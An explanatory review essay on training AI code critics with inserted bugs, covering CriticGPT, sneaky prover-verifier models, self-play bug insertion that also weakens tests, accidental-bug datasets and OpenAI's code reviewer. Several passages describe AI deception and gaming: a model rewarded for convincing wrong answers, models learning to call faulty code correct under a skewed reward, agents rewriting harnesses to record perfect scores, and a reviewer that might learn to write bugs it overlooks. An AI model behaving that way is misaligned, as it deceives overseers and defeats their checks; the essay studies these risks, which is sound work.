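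Nobody knows which search setting is best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would mean collecting a separate set of ratings and training a separate model for each balance between missed bugs and false alarms.

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it was starting to integrate similar models into its rating process. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, later wrote that CriticGPT itself "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". McAleese and colleagues did not release their dataset, because the work used real data from training the production version of ChatGPT, so outside researchers can't rerun the comparisons or see what kinds of bugs the contractors inserted.

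## Do inserted bugs stand in for real ones, and who inserts them now?

McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that inserted bugs are "quite different", as a group, from the mistakes language models make unprompted. They thought training models to insert the bugs, instead of paying people to, might narrow the difference, but they left this to future work. Researchers have since tried it in several ways. Most did so to train models that repair code, so their results apply to critics only indirectly.

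### A model trained to be convincingly wrong

A month after the CriticGPT paper, OpenAI described a possible replacement for the humans who inserted bugs. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play two roles on grade-school maths problems. It earned reward for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and repeated the process.

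Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound, with the flaw confined to a small part. Contractors working under time limits also got worse at recognising sneaky solutions, although this comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Kirchner and colleagues, who included McAleese and Leike, suggested using the sneaky model to do the tampering for critics.

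Two obstacles remain. First, the reward requires knowing the right answer to every problem, a requirement that tampering was supposed to remove. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the prompt for the sneaky model likewise includes the correct answer and an instruction to give a different one. Second, a sneaky solution comes without a note explaining the flaw, so someone has to find the flaw before checking a critique against it.

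### Inserting bugs and then fixing them

With code, tests can take the place of an answer key. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model insert bugs into real software projects and then try to repair them. Automatic checks confirmed that the bug broke tests that used to pass. The model also weakened the project's tests so that they no longer caught the bug, to imitate one that the developers had missed.

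If some repair attempts succeed and others fail, the reward for inserting a bug is 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the share that succeed. A bug that the model fixes one time in four earns 0.55, and one that it fixes three times in four earns −0.35. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the reward is −0.8. OpenAI also favoured hard bugs by requiring that a critic miss each one at least once in three tries, but it set no upper limit on difficulty.

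Rewarding any valid bug, regardless of its solve rate, worked almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model can learn little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. OpenAI's contractors had more information because they could read what the critic had written.

The instructions made more difference. When the researchers only told the model to insert a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, which were the least useful for training. It learned more when they told it to delete large pieces of code or undo old changes from the project's history. This training raised the best version's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, by 10.4 percentage points.

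Bugs made by deleting code are good practice for a model learning to fix bugs, but a missing function isn't much like a mistake a reviewer would overlook. Wei and colleagues concede that deletions are less natural than real bugs. They also reused the model's failed repairs as more realistic bugs, since developers introduce bugs by accident too.

### Bugs made by accident

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) directly compared accidental bugs with deliberate ones. They gave a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 access to 128 software projects. In one condition, they told it to insert a subtle bug that would make an existing test fail. In the other, they told it to add a new feature without breaking anything, and kept the result if a test failed anyway. If no test failed, the agent continued changing the code until one did.

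| | Real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Bugs inserted on purpose | Bugs made by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed, on average | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Net lines added, on average | 5.6 | 12.4 | 415.9 |
| Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Solved by GPT-5 | 65.7% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Solved by GPT-4o | 29.3% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The accidental bugs were harder for the two stronger models, though not for GPT-4o. They also made better training data. Sonwane and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter model that solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Further training on successful repairs of deliberate bugs left that score unchanged. With accidental bugs, the model solved 51.9%, and the share it solved in all three runs was 39.4%, compared with 33.0%.

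The gain is small, about ten problems out of 500, and the same kind of training slightly lowered the score of a 14-billion-parameter model. Sonwane and colleagues also say that training on the accidental bugs took about half as many examples (1,200 versus 2,300), but when describing their method, they give the same size for both sets.

It's less clear that the accidental bugs were more realistic, because the deliberate bugs are much closer in size to the real ones. The figure of 4.2 files is also a little mislading, because it counts every file the agent changed to add the feature, and the fault itself may be in one line.

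Sonwane and colleagues base their case for realism mainly on the types of bug. When they had a language model sort the bugs into categories, the accidental ones were distributed roughly as human-made bugs are. Most of the deliberate ones involved inconsistent state or data that two parts of a program share by mistake. But the researchers had asked for such bugs in their prompt, telling the agent to "focus on runtime state issues, reference sharing, timing dependencies" and similar problems, and to choose bugs that nobody could reliably find by reading the code. Another prompt might have produced a more natural mixture. Such bugs would also be a strange choice for training a critic like CriticGPT, which can only read the code.

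Sonwane and colleagues note that relying on accidental bugs will stop working if the agent gets good enough to add features without breaking anything. McAleese and colleagues chose tampering partly because severe bugs were scarce.

### Human-inserted bugs as the realistic ones

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, again had a single model insert bugs and fix them. The model earned the full reward for a bug that it could repair in one, two or three of four attempts. This reward does not favour realistic bugs, and many strange edits will make a test fail.

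To test whether the training carried over, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark from 127 programming tasks, each with four faulty programs. Annotators created one by making one to four small edits to a correct, human-written solution, and another by editing a language model's wrong answer. The other two were unedited failed attempts at the task by the models Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

As self-play went on, success on these programs rose and then fell, especially on the bugs that people had inserted or edited. Choi and colleagues concluded that the model was drifting towards difficult but unrealistic bugs. To prevent this, they introduced anchored self-play, which gave the model a reference set of 900 bugs, a quarter from each source. The model received extra reward for edits that resembled those in the set, and it sometimes practised on the reference bugs.

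| Percentage of bugs fixed | Human-inserted | Human-edited model errors | Qwen errors | gpt-oss errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored, human bugs only | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 32.0 |
| Anchored, model errors only | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 | 34.5 |
| Anchored, all four sources | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

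(Choi and colleagues seem to have swapped the averages for the two smaller reference sets. They print 34.4 for human bugs and 32.0 for model errors, which doesn't match the other columns.)

The full reference set raised the average by 7.0 points over ordinary self-play. Most of the gain was on the models' own errors, and the gain on human-inserted bugs was only 1.3 points. The drift is hard to see in this table, where self-play beats the untrained model on every source. This may be because Choi and colleagues chose the checkpoint to test by its score on separate validation tasks. In another of their comparisons, ordinary self-play fixed only 31.7% of the human-inserted bugs, so drift seems to vary a lot.

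The row most relevant to CriticGPT is the one with human bugs only. That reference set gave the best result on human-inserted bugs but helped little with errors that models make unprompted. On gpt-oss errors it was slightly worse than no reference set, by 1.6 points, which is only two programs. Human bugs were still useful in combination, since the full set did better on both models' errors than a set of model errors alone.

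Human-inserted bugs were also far easier to fix. Without test results, a Claude Sonnet model repaired 76.4% of them, compared with 15.7% of the Qwen errors and 13.4% of the gpt-oss errors. One likely reason is that a program with an inserted bug is otherwise correct, so undoing a small edit repairs it, whereas a model's wrong answer may rest on a misunderstanding of the task. For example, one task asked for an analysis of the "sum of rows" of a table. The correct solution adds up the numbers within each row, but both models added the rows to each other. The annotator had understood the task and inserted a bug by changing a setting in the analysis.

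This is some evidence that CriticGPT learned to leave out types of error that contractors seldom insert. It's hard to insert a misunderstanding by editing a few lines of a correct answer. But OpenAI's contractors started from ChatGPT's code rather than from human-written solutions, so their tampered answers may also have contained some of ChatGPT's own misunderstandings.

Sonwane and colleagues treat deliberate bugs as artificial, while Choi and colleagues use them as examples of realism. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from who inserted the bugs and what they were trying to do. Choi and colleagues asked people for ordinary programming mistakes, such as a wrong constant or a missing edge case. Sonwane and colleagues asked an agent for bugs that would require a debugger. OpenAI's contractors were also people, but they were trying to get their bugs past a critic, which may have led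 them away from ordinary mistakes.

### From fixers to critics

Both papers measure repair, and a fixer starts with more information than a critic. Choi and colleagues showed the fixer the failed tests, and Sonwane and colleagues gave it a bug report. A fixer can also safely assume that every program is broken, but a critic that assumes this will report hallucinated bugs whenever the code is fine.

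An obvious remedy is to include programs that are known to be correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, gave small language models short Python functions, half of them correct and half with a bug introduced by a single change. In one pair, the correct function calculates a term of an arithmetic progression as *a* + (*n* − 1)*d*, and the faulty one uses *n* − 2. The model must either call the function correct or call it buggy and give an input that exposes the bug. For *a* = 1, *n* = 5 and *d* = 2, the correct function returns 9 and the faulty one returns 7, which a program can confirm without a human judge.

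Bottman and Oblomkov gave the model a reward *b* whenever it answered "correct", even if that was wrong, and *r* for each confirmed bug. If a bug report on a faulty program is confirmed with probability *p*, its average reward is *pr*, so training should favour honest reports when *pr* is greater than *b*. When *pr* was well below *b*, models learned to call faulty programs correct. But too large a reward for bugs caused false alarms. Two code models recognised correct programs about as often as before training when *pr* was twice *b*, but only 45% and 52% of them when it was three times *b*.

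Including equal numbers of correct and faulty programs makes false alarms easy to count, though it doesn't prevent them. The unmodified answers in CriticGPT's training data couldn't be used to count them, because nobody knew which answers were correct.

The other worry was that a critic might notice the edit instead of the bug. A remedy comes from research on AI agents that rewrite their own harness, the program that runs the agent and records its results. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) wanted to test whether models could spot rewrites that cheat, for instance by recording a perfect score regardless of the result. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol insert such edits into real harness changes and, for each one, write a harmless edit in the same place with the same apparent purpose. Because the same model wrote both, its style doesn't reveal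 which edit is harmful.

Tampering could use the same kind of pairs. In the made-up "/safedir" example, the contractor replaced a correct check with one that only tests whether the path starts with "/safedir". A harmless edit to the same line would test whether the path starts with "/safedir/", where the final slash keeps out files in "/safedir_old".

### Flaws outside code

Many of these methods need code that can be run, but McAleese and colleagues had hoped that tampering would also work for tasks without automatic scoring. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) shows the expert work this takes in other fields. It collects long answers to questions in areas including medicine, maths, science and Lojban, a constructed language, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. Models made the medical errors without being asked to. Experts wrote the flawed solutions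 to graduate-level science questions, and elsewhere models introduced flaws that experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote.

The notes make it possible to check whether a model has found the actual flaw, as CBI does for code. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. The hardest task used arguments with a correct verdict about a program but faulty reasoning. The best model identified the faulty reasoning 40.1% of the time, compared with 26.4% for human experts.

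Even a known flaw can be hard to locate. When Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed version of a science solution, it agreed with the author about the first error only 78.5% of the time. Some critiques that seem to miss a reference flaw may describe the same mistake at a different step. Recchia and colleagues also accept that introduced flaws are always somewhat artificial and may differ from the errors a deceptive model would make.

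### OpenAI's code reviewer

By late 2025, OpenAI was using an AI reviewer on all its internal pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Trębacz and colleagues credit CriticGPT with shaping their methods, but CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and received only one short block of code. The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review helped further.

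They decided to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if the time it is expected to save exceeds the time needed to check it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth 0.5 × 60 − 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 20 minutes. With a 15% chance, it is worth −4.5 minutes, and the reviewer should leave it out. Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice for models that check code during training, preferring false alarms to missed bugs.

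Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share of comments that were correct could be higher or lower, since people can ignore a good comment or act on a bad one. In a talk about the system, Trębacz described dismissing a comment as wrong, then discovering after an hour's work that it was right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't their own.

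The reviewer is also the same underlying model that writes much of the code, so it might learn to produce bugs that its own reviews miss. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure this directly. As a rough check, they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes, and find a rate of 46% on code written entirely by the model and 53% on human code.

OpenAI estimated how many bugs the reviewer catches by using problems that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. As OpenAI points out, this test set contains only problems that people have already identified. If the reviewer reports something new, the test can't show whether it is right. CriticGPT's detected bugs had much the same limitation, which inserted bugs avoid. Neither the post nor the talk discloses whether OpenAI used inserted bugs to train the new reviewer. Trębacz did mention that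 developers' responses to the reviewer's comments are another source of training data.
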